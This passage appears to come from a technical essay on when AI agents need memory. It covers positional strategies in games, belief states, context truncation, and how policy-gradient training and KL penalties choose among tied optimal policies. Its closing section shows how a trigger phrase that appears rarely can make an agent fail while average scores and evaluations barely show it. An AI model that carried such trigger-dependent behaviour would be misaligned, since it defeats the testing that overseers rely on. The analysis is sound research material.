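The monotone condition matters because different pasts can lead to the same position. Bouyer and colleagues explain that if a player needs to distinguish two pasts, one can build a graph in which they merge, and a memoryless strategy then fails there. Their own theorem covers objectives that need some memory, in the form of a finite device that summarises the past by updating its internal state as it reads the colours. Both players can play optimally with a given device on all graphs exactly if the ranking and its reverse are monotone and selective among pasts and cycles that the device treats alike. One cannot derive this by adding the device's state to each position and applying the older theorem, because that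 theorem needs a guarantee for all graphs and the enlarged graphs are only some of them.

Ohlmann characterises objectives that are positional for one player, however much memory the opponent needs, on graphs of any size. Each infinite colour sequence has a cost that the player wants to keep low. The characterisation uses a reference graph whose positions are ordered from low to high so that every non-empty set has a lowest member. Higher positions allow all the colour sequences that lower ones allow, so their worst possible cost is at least as high. The reference graph must also be universal, meaning that every graph up to a given size maps into it without changing any position's cost. If such reference graphs exist for every size, the objective is positional. Ohlmann proves the converse for objectives with a neutral colour, roughly one that can appear any number of times along a path without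 affecting the cost.

The proof turns a strategy with memory into one without. The original strategy may move differently on different visits to the same position. Ohlmann maps all these visits into the reference graph and picks one with the lowest image. The new strategy makes the move from that visit every time it reaches the position. The order on the reference graph guarantees that the new strategy does no worse than the old one.

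*Positional ω-regular languages* (Antonio Casares and Pierre Ohlmann, 2024) gives a more concrete test for ω-regular objectives, which are those that a finite automaton can recognise. A parity automaton reads the colours and produces a number at each step, and it accepts a sequence if the smallest number that appears infinitely often is even. An ω-regular objective is positional exactly when it has a deterministic parity automaton that is "ε-completable". Roughly, this means one can add silent moves that rank the automaton's states from better to worse, without making it accept any new sequence.

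The objective of seeing both colours fails this test. Its automaton needs one state for "only red so far" and another for "only blue so far". Adding a silent move from the red state to the blue one makes the automaton accept an endless run of red, and adding the reverse move instead makes it accept an endless run of blue. Neither state is simply better than the other, so the player has to know which one applies.

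The same theorem shows that ω-regular objectives positional on finite graphs are also positional on infinite ones. *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives* (Casares and Ohlmann, 2025) extends the approach to objectives that need up to k memory states, where k = 1 is the positional case. It also reports that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether an ω-regular objective is positional.

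### Who supplies the summary?

An opponent can reply that all the content now lies in the choice of summary, which the theorem doesn't supply. The full history meets both conditions in every environment, so the theorem alone gives no reason to prefer a smaller summary. Sinha and Mahajan treat finding the best way to update a summary as a separate, harder question. The belief state is always available in principle, but computing it requires exact knowledge of the environment's dynamics. Bouyer and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem for games also doesn't help anyone find a suitable memory device or the smallest one.

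I think this reply is right about where the content lies, but it doesn't show that the theorems have none. Once the environment and the reward are fixed, whether a proposed summary is sufficient is a matter of fact. It is insufficient if any two histories have the same summary but the same action has different expected rewards after each. The opponent can always make the door relevant by choosing a reward that depends on it, but that changes the decision problem.

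The reply is stronger when nobody has written the reward down. Suppose a developer claims that an agent repairing software needs only the current files and the latest test results, and so would gain nothing from remembering the earlier conversation. The claim is false if the user said at the start not to change a certain file and the reward depends on whether the agent obeys. Conversations with and without that instruction can lead to identical files and test results but different best next edits. The agent's summary of its history must then include the instruction, and the developer can discover this only by knowing what the reward depends on.

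## The case that the assumptions fail for deployed agents

The standard theorem assumes that the agent sees a state that determines the probabilities of what happens next, and that its score is a sum of rewards for single steps. A critic can object that deployed agents rarely meet these assumptions, so the theorem applies to a different kind of agent. Deployed agents see tool outputs rather than the world state, people often judge their work by what a whole run achieved, and software may delete part of their context.

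### The agent does not see the world state

In the earlier example of the room with two keys, key A opens the safe for agents that came by the front door and key B opens it for the others. An agent that acts only on the observation "in the room" cannot choose well in both cases. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general theorem about memory.

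In the model, the environment is in one of several hidden *domains*, which stays fixed during an episode and affects the transition probabilities but not the rewards. The agent sees the current state and its goal. It stores its history h in a memory M = f(h) and chooses actions based on the memory and the goal. Here f can be any function, so the model includes agents that keep their whole history.

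The theorem applies to two domains with a *shared bottleneck*, a state that meets two conditions:

- In each domain, every policy that is close enough to optimal reaches the bottleneck at a particular step t with probability at least ρ. The step may differ between the domains.
- Each domain has its own set of good actions at the bottleneck, and the two sets have no action in common. Every good action has a value at least Δ higher than any other action, assuming optimal play afterwards.

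In the example, the bottleneck is the room, and the good actions are "take key A" in one domain and "take key B" in the other.

Suppose the agent's expected return is within ε of the optimum in every domain and for every goal. Write η = ε/(ργᵗΔ) for the first domain and η′ for the same expression in the second. The theorem is that the distributions of the agent's memory at the bottleneck, one for each domain, are at least this far apart:

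total variation distance ≥ 1 − η − η′

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the right-hand side is negative, the theorem gives no information.

The proof has three steps:

1. A bad action at the bottleneck costs at least Δ, discounted by γᵗ. If the agent takes a bad action there with probability q, it loses at least ργᵗΔq. This loss cannot exceed ε, so q is at most η in the first domain and η′ in the second.
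2. The agent therefore takes an action from the first domain's good set with probability at least 1 − η in the first domain. In the second domain those actions are all bad, so it takes one with probability at most η′.
3. The agent's action probabilities depend only on its memory and goal. Since the goal is the same, only a difference in memory can explain the difference in behaviour, and the memory distributions must be at least as far apart as the two probabilities.

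For example, suppose that every policy reaches the bottleneck at step 20 in both domains, γ is 0.99, Δ is 0.5, and the agent comes within 0.05 of the optimum. Then γ²⁰ is about 0.818, so η = η′ = 0.05/(0.818 × 0.5) ≈ 0.122. The memory distributions are therefore at least 1 − 0.244 ≈ 0.76 apart. If both domains were equally likely, an observer who saw only the agent's memory could name the domain correctly at least 87 per cent of the time.

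The bound also gives a minimum loss for an agent that cannot tell the domains apart. A policy that uses only the current state has the same memory at the bottleneck in both domains, so the distance is 0. In the example, ε must then be at least 0.20 in one of the domains. The same holds for an agent with perfect memory if nothing before step 20 reveals the domain, because Yamin and colleagues compare the agent with an optimum that knows the domain from the start.

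ForkWorld, a grid used to test agents, has a corridor that leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. In the normal domain, the actions "up" and "down" move the agent in those directions, and in the swapped domain they do the opposite. The agent sees its position and which end it should reach. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching that end and loses 0.01 for each step. For each goal, a deterministic memoryless policy can succeed in only one of the two domains, because if it enters the wrong arm and returns to the fork, it makes the same choice again. It therefore succeeds at most half the time.

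The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, with eight random seeds. The experiment then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the domain from each agent's internal activations at the fork.

| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy on return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Window of three steps, with actions | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, positions only | 0.75 | 0.97 |
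| Recurrent network, positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Memoryless, told the domain | 1.00 | – |
| Recurrent network, told the domain | 0.78 | – |

The memoryless agent did worse than the 0.5 it could have reached by always choosing the same action. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals at the fork, where the agent often dithered until time ran out. The recurrent network succeeded no more often when it was given the domain, so missing information cannot explain all of its failures.

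On the first visit to the fork, the classifier's accuracy was 0.48, no better than chance, for all four agents without the domain label, because nothing in the corridor reveals the domain. The agents with memory learned the domain by entering an arm and seeing where they went.

The experiment illustrates why memory helps but doesn't test the theorem's bound. An agent that knew the domain would pass the fork only once on the way to its goal, so the theorem's conditions concern the first visit. Any agent has to guess on that visit, so none can be near-optimal in both domains in the theorem's sense.

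By a second theorem, if such a memory is enough to predict action values within an error of ε₁ for a family of goals that each test what happens one step ahead, then some decoder can recover the probabilities of the next state from it. The decoder's error is at most 2(ε₁ + ε₂), where ε₂ measures how well the goals cover the relevant predictions. In ForkWorld, a decoder that used the memory of the recurrent agent without action inputs mispredicted the next position at the fork 17 per cent of the time, while always guessing the most common next position was wrong 46 per cent of the time. For the memoryless agent, the decoder and the constant guess were both wrong 28 per cent of the time.

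### The objective is not a sum of rewards

Suppose a patrol robot stands between two gates and can walk to either one and back. Its task is to keep visiting both gates forever. As in the game with a red and a blue loop, a deterministic positional policy fails, but two memory states are enough.

The standard theorem implies that no reward based only on the robot's position and action can fully express this task. For any such reward and any discount factor below 1, some optimal policy is deterministic and positional, and that policy neglects one of the gates. A developer who trains the robot on such a reward therefore cannot infer that it patrols both gates, even if its policy is optimal.

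A robot without memory can still succeed if it tosses a fair coin before each trip, since it then visits both gates infinitely often with probability 1.

Tossing a coin doesn't help if the robot must alternate strictly. Casares and Ohlmann (2022), in *Characterising memory in infinite games*, give the example of an objective that requires the player to produce the colours a, b, a, b and so on for ever. A player who chooses by tossing a coin will eventually repeat a colour, with probability 1. Two memory states are enough to win every winnable game with this objective, but some of those games can't be won with only one.

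Finite memory is enough for every ω-regular objective. In later work, Casares and Ohlmann show that computing how many memory states such an objective needs is in the complexity class NP. Roughly, this means a computer can quickly check an answer if it is also given a suitable proof.

Exploration gives an example closer to everyday reinforcement learning. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) considers an agent that receives no reward and should spread its visits evenly over the states. The paper measures evenness by the entropy −Σ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. This entropy is highest when all shares are equal.

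One can compute this entropy from the shares averaged over infinitely many runs. Markov policies, which may use the state and the time, are sufficient in this case because they can reproduce the average shares of any history-dependent policy. One can also compute the entropy of each run and average the results. Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic history-dependent policy is always optimal for this second objective, while Markov policies can fall short. They do so after any history at which every optimal Markov policy has to randomise.

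They illustrate this with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore each once. If it tosses a coin each time it is in the middle, it may explore the same room twice. A clock would solve this particular problem, because the agent could go left at the start and right at half-time.

That solution no longer works if the start is random. Suppose an agent starts in the left or the right room with equal probability, walks into the hall, and then has time to enter one room. It reaches the same hall at the same time from either start, so any Markov policy enters the unexplored room with probability one half, while an agent that remembers its start can always enter it.

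A run that covers both rooms and the hall has an entropy of log 3, or about 1.10, while a run that returns to the first room has an entropy of about 0.64. Markov policies therefore average 0.87 per run, compared with 1.10 for the agent with memory. But over infinitely many runs, an agent that tosses a fair coin in the hall also spends a third of its time in each place, so the average time in each place doesn't distinguish the two policies.

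The same problem arises when a user asks an agent to check every server on a list in one session. An agent that picks servers at random may cover the list evenly over many sessions and still miss half of it in a single session. But a good way of using the history may be hard to find. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best history-dependent policy for a single run is NP-hard.

### Software cuts the context

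When a run outgrows the context window, software may drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary, so different histories can lead to the same window. A language model that only writes text is still a Markov chain over its windows. But once the agent acts on an environment, the next observation also depends on the environment's state. Two agents may have identical windows even though only one has already moved a database, so the same command can succeed for one and fail for the other.

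The loss from treating such a window as the state can be arbitrarily large. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves this with a process that has two hidden states, a and b, which look identical to the agent. Action A always leads to state a, and action B always leads to state b. The reward is 1 if the action changes the state and −1 if it doesn't.

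With γ = 0.9 and both starting positions equally likely, the expected returns are:

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| See the position and always change it | 10 |
| Alternate A and B without seeing the position | 9 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0 |
| Always take the same action | −9 |

The only deterministic memoryless policies are "always A" and "always B", and both lose 1 on every step after the first. Multiplying the payoffs by 1,000 makes these losses 1,000 times larger. Alternating between A and B is better than any memoryless policy, but the agent has to remember its last action or the time.

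The best memoryless policy here is to choose each action by flipping a fair coin. If the agent takes A with probability p at every step, it changes the position with probability 2p(1 − p) from the second step on. Its expected payoff per step is then 4p(1 − p) − 1 = −(1 − 2p)². In the room with two prizes, the expected reward was linear in p, so a deterministic policy was always among the best. Here the expected payoff is quadratic in p, highest at p = ½ and lowest at the two deterministic policies, p = 0 and p = 1.

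The difference arises because the agent's policy changes what the screen reveals. Under "always A", the device is in position a from the second step on, while under the coin both positions are equally likely. The probabilities of what follows an action therefore depend on the policy as well as the observation, which violates the Markov assumption. Singh and colleagues also show that sometimes no memoryless policy is best for every observation, because a policy change that raises the value of one observation can lower the value of another.

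These are worst cases. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that memoryless policies can do fairly well in many partially observable problems, although finding the best one is NP-hard. A little memory can also remove the problem. If the window includes the agent's last action, the agent knows the device's position after the first step and can get a reward of 1 at every later step.

How much an agent loses therefore depends on which text the software removes. A fixed window of recent steps can drop an important fact even if that fact takes up little text. In ForkWorld, an agent with a three-step window would forget the domain if it tested an arm and then spent more than three steps in the corridor. A summary that recorded the domain correctly could preserve it for the whole run.

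### Using beliefs as states

A defender of the theorems can reply that the critic has chosen too small a state. If the agent cannot see the world state, it can act on its belief state, which is a sufficient summary of the history. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) applies this construction to language-model agents.

Let b(s) be the current probability of world state s. After action a and observation o, the new belief is:

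b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / C

The sum over all previous states s predicts how the world has changed. Z(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o if the new state is s′, and dividing by C makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation. Beliefs therefore form a decision process that the agent fully observes, and some positional policy on it is optimal.

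Chattopadhayay and Halder use a standard test problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. After hearing the tiger on the left once, the agent believes with probability 0.85 that it is there, so the expected reward for opening the right door is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After hearing it on the left twice, the probability is about 0.97, and the expected reward is about +6.7.

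As with the empty drawers, different histories can lead to the same belief. For example, hearing left, right and left produces the same belief as hearing left once. The restored theorem therefore excludes some policies, unlike the theorem on the tree of histories.

Using a belief as the state also works in the other examples with hidden information. In ForkWorld, the belief is the probability that the controls are swapped, and in the device example it is the probability of each position. Truncating the context does no harm if a separate program has used every observation to update the belief. If the objective isn't a sum of rewards, the state needs more than a belief about the world. It must also record which gate the patrol robot visited last, or how often the explorer has visited each place.

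This answers the objection in principle, but is hard to apply in practice. The update requires the transition and observation probabilities, and if they are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds for the real environment. A direct update also takes on the order of n² operations for n world states, and n is about a billion if the world state consists of just 30 unknown yes-or-no facts.

Choosing the best action is hard even for an agent with a correct belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that the exact planning problem is PSPACE-hard with a finite deadline, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Without a deadline, it is undecidable, so no algorithm solves every case. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, call methods that estimate the hidden state "notoriously expensive" and instead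 study memoryless policies that randomise.

The agent also has to act on the belief. Two histories that imply the same belief are different texts, and a language model may respond to them differently. Chattopadhayay and Halder therefore had a separate program compute the belief and showed GPT-4o only the result. In the tiger problem, this agent succeeded in 38 of 40 episodes. GPT-4o succeeded in 32 when it saw only the latest observation, and in the same number when it tracked its own belief in words.

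This is weak evidence. A second run of the agent with the computed belief succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes. On a larger task with 64 hidden states, the differences in return were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment also didn't include an agent that saw its full history, so it doesn't show that a belief works better than an untruncated context.

A transformer could in principle compute the belief from its context, but this too has limits. In *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs*, Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) consider a task in which the agent reads a string of zeros and ones, then must report whether the number of ones is even. The hidden state is a single bit determined by the full history. Changing one early digit reverses the correct answer, but with standard attention, the change's effect on the network's final representation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where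 n is the string's length.

Lu and colleagues conclude that if the action probabilities change smoothly with this representation, no fixed transformer can solve the task at every length. The proof doesn't cover an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, because a tiny difference can then change its choice. An agent that can write notes can also avoid the problem by recording after each digit whether the count so far is even. Each update then needs only the last note and the new digit.

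## Why the existence of a memoryless optimum does not select it

Suppose the agent can read the world state from its context, its score is a discounted sum of rewards, and no software cuts the text. The standard theorem then applies, so some optimal policy ignores everything in the history except the world state. Training might still produce a different optimal policy that responds to the rest of the history.

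### The full set of optimal policies

The *value gap* of an action measures how much worse it is than the best action in the same state, assuming optimal play afterwards:

g(s, a) = V(s) − [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V is the solution of the Bellman optimality equation. The gap is zero for the best actions and positive for all others.

For any policy, with or without memory, the gaps along its path add up to everything it loses compared with the optimum:

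V(s₀) − E[return] = E[ g(s₀, a₀) + γ g(s₁, a₁) + γ² g(s₂, a₂) + … ]

This follows from the proof of the standard theorem, which chained one inequality per step. The expected gap at step t is the difference between the two sides of that step's inequality, so the discounted gaps sum to the exact shortfall. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, credit a more general version, the performance-difference lemma, to Sham Kakade and John Langford.

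No gap is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. A history-dependent policy is therefore optimal if and only if it takes only best actions after every history it reaches with positive probability. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, likewise describe the optimal positional policies as those that use only best actions in each state.

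Suppose n histories lead to a state with k tied best actions. A deterministic optimal policy can choose any of the k actions after each history, which gives kⁿ possibilities. Only k of them use the same action after every history. With two doors and two equally good prizes, that is 2 of the 4 possibilities. With ten histories and three tied actions, it is 3 of the 59,049.

Ties are common in the work of language-model agents. An agent that needs to read two files can often do so in either order, and it can word a code comment in many ways without affecting any test. If it reads the files in alphabetical order after a polite request and in reverse order after a curt one, it may still do the task just as well.

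If there are no ties, k and kⁿ are both 1, and every optimal policy makes the same choice after all the histories it reaches that end in the same state. Training that finds an exact optimum must then produce an agent that ignores irrelevant history, at least after the histories it reaches. But this conclusion requires the absence of ties as well as the existence of a positional optimum.

Even without ties, optimality in training doesn't constrain what a policy does after histories that never occur there. Suppose prize A is strictly better and training uses only the front and side doors, so every optimal policy takes A after either one. If a deployed agent enters the same room by a back door, its history is new even though it has seen the world state before. A policy that takes A after the front and side doors but B after the back door is still optimal in training. A positional policy couldn't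 do this, so the developer could prevent it by restricting the agent to positional policies.

### Counting policies does not give probabilities

The figures 59,049 and 3 would imply that a trained agent will almost certainly depend on its history if training were equally likely to end at each of these policies, but there is no reason to expect this. Training starts from particular weights and changes them by a particular rule, and many settings of the weights can implement the same policy. A network that receives no information about the door always ends up with a policy that ignores it, even though the decision problem still has just as many optimal history-dependent policies.

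The count does show that something other than the reward must determine which optimal policy the agent follows. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formally model a highly capable agent that maximises expected reward. Several policies may achieve the maximum, so they add a tie-breaking rule. They number all possible probability distributions over outcomes in advance and pick the lowest-numbered one that achieves the maximum. If several policies produce this distribution, they use a second numbering to pick one of them.

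If two prizes are equally good, the numbering might put first the distribution in which the agent gets prize A 60 per cent of the time. "A from the front, B from the side" and its positional substitute both produce that distribution. Another numbering might lead to "always A". In this model, whether the agent responds to the door depends on an arbitrary list. For a trained agent, it depends instead on the starting weights and the learning algorithm.

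### Which optimum policy-gradient methods prefer

Policy-gradient methods change a policy's weights in the direction that increases its expected return. Actor-critic methods also train a critic to estimate the return that follows each action.

Hu and colleagues study a simple actor-critic method with no explicit reward for exploring or acting randomly. They assume a finite set of states, each described by a list of numerical features. For each action, the expected reward and next features are linear functions of the current features. The policy gives each action a score that is linear in the features, then turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. All weights start at zero, so the agent initially gives every action the same probability.

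They compare the policy during training with the maximum-entropy optimal policy π̄, which chooses uniformly among the best actions in each state. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π̄ ‖ π) = Σ π̄(a | s) log [ π̄(a | s) / π(a | s) ],

averaged over the states that π̄ visits. The divergence is zero if the two policies agree in those states, and it becomes infinite if π gives no probability to an action that π̄ uses. Hu and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes and with high probability, the divergence never exceeds log m + 1/(1 − γ)², where m is the number of actions. Training therefore never drives the probability of a tied best action all the way to zero.

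The theorem doesn't show that the policy approaches π̄, and its bound is loose. With two actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 100.7. In a problem with a single state and two tied actions, this allows one action's probability to be as low as about 10⁻⁸⁸. Hu and colleagues call the effect a weak form of implicit bias, meaning a preference for some solutions that comes from the algorithm rather than the objective.

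A real preference for high entropy would favour a memoryless policy, because the set of best actions depends only on the world state, and so does a uniform choice among them. But Müller and Cayci's result suggests that the preference for uniform choices comes from starting with a uniform policy.

They analyse the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in the action probabilities instead of the change in the weights. Their policy is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and the algorithm uses exact gradients in continuous time. In terms of the ordinary discounted return, each probability changes at the rate

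dπ(a | s)/dt = A(s, a) π(a | s).

The *advantage* A(s, a) is the expected gain from taking action a once in state s and then following the current policy, rather than following it from the start. Müller and Cayci prove that the policy converges to the optimal policy closest to the initial one. They measure closeness by the KL divergence from the initial policy in each state, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the initial policy gives every action some probability, and that every policy that does so visits all states.

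If an agent can have only finitely many histories, we can apply this theorem with each history as a state. Suppose the agent initially takes prize A with probability 0.8 after entering by the front door and 0.3 after entering by the side door. If the prizes are equally good, both have an advantage of zero after either door, so the equation leaves these probabilities unchanged. After training, the agent's choice still depends on the door, even though "always A" and "always B" are also optimal. An agent that initially takes each prize with probability 0.5 after either door also keeps those probabilities, so its choice never comes to depend on the door.

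Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove a similar result for tasks in which a model gives a single answer and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If we sample from the initial model and discard the wrong answers, the correct ones keep their original relative proportions, and their distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the initial model of any distribution that contains only correct answers. Under regularity conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully correct policy that the model can represent. One condition is that if the model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them, which need not hold for a neural network.

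Their experiments support a weaker version of this claim. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, without a penalty for moving away from the initial model. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning changed the model less, as measured by KL divergence, than training on fixed example answers did.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a small network to label handwritten digits, counting any even digit as correct for an image of an even digit and any odd digit as correct for an odd one, so each image had five equally correct answers. Reinforcement learning again kept the network closer to its initial state than training on an arbitrary set of correct labels did. But when they computed the fully correct set of labels closest to the initial network and trained on it directly, the network retained more of its earlier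 skills than it did with reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning came near the closest solution without quite reaching it. None of these experiments tested whether an irrelevant part of the input affected the choice among equally correct answers.

### Histories outside training

If the policy is a table, the entry for a history that never occurs in training keeps its initial value. A network uses the same weights for many histories, so training on some of them can change its behaviour after others.

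*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies shared weights in a setting simple enough for exact results. The state x is a list of D numbers, and the controller chooses the action u = Kx, where K is a matrix of weights that starts at zero. The next state is Ax + Bu, and the cost is the sum of the squared entries of all the states over H steps. The initial states used in training do not span the state space, so infinitely many controllers achieve the lowest possible training cost but behave differently when started from other states.

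Each update changes K only along directions that the system visits during training. The controller's action therefore stays at its initial value of zero for any state at right angles to all of these directions. A controller that didn't start at zero would likewise keep its initial response to such states.

A controller can learn to handle initial states it never started from in training if the system's motion carries it into new directions. Razin and colleagues construct a system that moves through all D coordinates in turn and train a controller on it from a single initial state. With a suitable step size, the controller's error from unseen initial states is at most 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)² times that of a controller that is optimal in training but does nothing in directions the training state doesn't cover. With D = 5 and H = 20, the bound is about 10 per cent.

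For systems with random dynamics, the theorem guarantees only a very small improvement. With five dimensions and two steps, the guaranteed reduction in expected error from the first update is about 0.01 per cent. The experiments suggest that the real effect is often larger, including for nonlinear systems and neural networks.

These results concern physical states rather than texts, but they suggest how an agent might respond to the back door. If its network represents a back-door entry mostly with features that also occur in front-door and side-door runs, learning to take A after those doors will also affect its choice after the back door. If the network uses features that never appeared in training, training may leave its initial response unchanged.

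### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers often add a term to the objective that penalises the agent for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model that training starts from. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, write this objective for language models, with all tokens so far as the state:

E[r(τ)] − β E[ log ( π(τ) / π_ref(τ) ) ]

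Here τ is a whole run, π(τ) and π_ref(τ) are the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give to the agent's choices in it, and β > 0 is the penalty weight. The second expectation is the KL divergence of π from π_ref.

For the last choice of a run, we can find the optimum directly. Let h be the history and r(a) the reward for action a, and define

π*(a | h) = π_ref(a | h) exp(r(a)/β) / Z(h),

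where Z(h) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log Z(h) + β log [π*(a | h)/π_ref(a | h)]. If we substitute this into the objective for the last choice, the terms with π_ref cancel and we get

β log Z(h) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the agent's policy, and the second is zero only if π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum after history h. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) gives the expression for how far any other policy falls short.

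The odds of A against B at the optimum are therefore

π*(A | h) / π*(B | h) = [ π_ref(A | h) / π_ref(B | h) ] × exp((a − b)/β),

where a and b are the values of the prizes. If the prizes are equally good, the last factor is 1 and the agent keeps the reference policy's odds, including any dependence on the history.

Suppose the reference policy takes A with probability 0.8 after the front door and 0.3 after the side door. Its odds are 4 and 3/7. If A is worth 0.1 more than B and β is 0.1, both odds increase by a factor of e ≈ 2.72, to about 10.9 and 1.16. The following table shows the probability of taking A for different value gaps, always with β = 0.1:

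| Advantage of A over B | After the front door | After the side door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 |

In every row, the odds of A are 4/(3/7) ≈ 9.3 times as high after the front door as after the side door. The reward moves both probabilities towards 1, which makes the difference hard to see in behaviour, but it doesn't change the ratio of the odds.

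When the prizes are equally good, the penalised objective makes responding to the door strictly better than ignoring it. The best policy that treats both doors alike takes A with probability 0.62 and incurs an average penalty of about 0.014, while an agent that keeps the reference odds incurs none. This is consistent with the standard theorem because the penalty contains log π_ref(a | h), which acts like a reward that depends on the door, so "in the room" is no longer a sufficient summary of the history. If the reference policy depended only on the world state, the penalty would too, and the penalised problem would have a memoryless optimum.

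For earlier choices, the reward r(a) in the formula must also include the value of what follows, net of later penalties. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version of this kind that applies the formula separately to each context. The optimum can then change the reference policy's odds between two actions even when both lead to the same reward. Suppose an agent chooses between two corridors, each ending in a pair of switches, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The reference policy picks the better switch 90 per cent of the time in the left corridor and 10 per cent of the time in the right one. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of going left by about 9, because picking the better switch there requires a smaller departure from the reference policy.

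Removing the penalty need not change this. Müller and Cayci show that their unpenalised method, after running for time t, reaches exactly the optimum of the penalised objective with β = 1/t. An agent that starts from the reference policy above, with a value gap of 0.1, therefore passes through the probabilities 0.92 and 0.54 at time 10.

Another form of penalty swaps the two policies in the KL divergence. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that the optimum can still concentrate on one strategy under this penalty if the reward gap is large enough compared with β. The paper's formula for the optimum again leaves the reference odds unchanged when the rewards tie. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.1, the probabilities of A would be about 0.89 and 0.55.

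These calculations describe exact optima, and real training can end elsewhere. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected return itself pushes a policy towards a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty merely opposes this pressure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a collapse for bigram models, which choose each token using only the one before it. With eight random base models, training under a KL-penalised objective drove the share of valid outputs towards 1, but the outputs lost almost all their variety. The bigram policy closest to the desired distribution produced valid outputs only 43 per cent of the time on average, so bigram models seem unable to both match that distribution and earn the full reward.

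In language models, the effect of the penalty varies with the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, the initial model scored 0.91 on a measure of how varied its solutions were, and the model trained with the largest penalty scored 0.93. On a mathematical task, that penalty preserved little variety, and the model solved only 21 per cent of problems within eight attempts. A model trained with a method that rehearsed solutions found earlier in training solved 82 per cent.

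Such a collapse removes randomness but not necessarily history dependence. An agent that begins with the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 could end up always taking A after the front door and B after the side door. This policy is deterministic, and it is optimal if the prizes are equally good, but it depends on the door more strongly than the reference policy did.

### Near-optimal policies

Training rarely finds an exact optimum, which leaves more room for history dependence. Let e be a policy's *regret*, the amount by which its expected return falls short of the optimum, and let d be any positive value gap. The sum of the gaps along the policy's path equals e, after discounting and averaging. Every choice with a gap of at least d contributes at least d times its discount factor to this sum. Therefore

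expected discounted number of choices with a gap of d or more ≤ e/d.

With e = 0.01 and d = 0.5, this number is at most 0.02, so the agent can make such a bad choice in the first step of a run at most 2 per cent of the time, whatever its history. A near-optimal policy must therefore agree with the optimal one on most early choices that matter a great deal.

The bound is much weaker when the choice has little effect on return. Suppose prize A is worth 1 and prize B is worth 0.9, and an agent takes A with the probabilities from the table, 0.92 after the front door and 0.54 after the side door. It takes B about 23.5 per cent of the time, so its average return is about 0.976 and its regret is only 0.0235, even though its probability of taking A differs by 38 percentage points between the two doors.

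Discounting also weakens the bound for late choices. With γ = 0.9, an agent could make a choice with a gap of 0.5 at every step from step 59 on and still have regret below 0.01. This would matter if people used the agent for long tasks but trained or evaluated it with a discounted score.

Rare histories allow the largest departures. If a history occurs at step t with probability q, the expected loss after it can be as high as e/(qγᵗ). Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and an agent earns 0 when a particular phrase appears at the start of a run and 1 otherwise. If the phrase appears once in 10,000 runs, the average return is 0.9999, so a developer who looks only at the average would see almost no difference from an agent that always earns 1.

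A developer who tests this agent in 10,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the phrase. Even if it appears, random variation can hide its effect. For an agent that otherwise succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the standard error of the average over 10,000 runs is 0.003, while the phrase lowers the expected average by only about 0.0001. If the behaviour after the phrase reduced a run's return by 100 instead of 1, it would lower the expected average by only 0.01.

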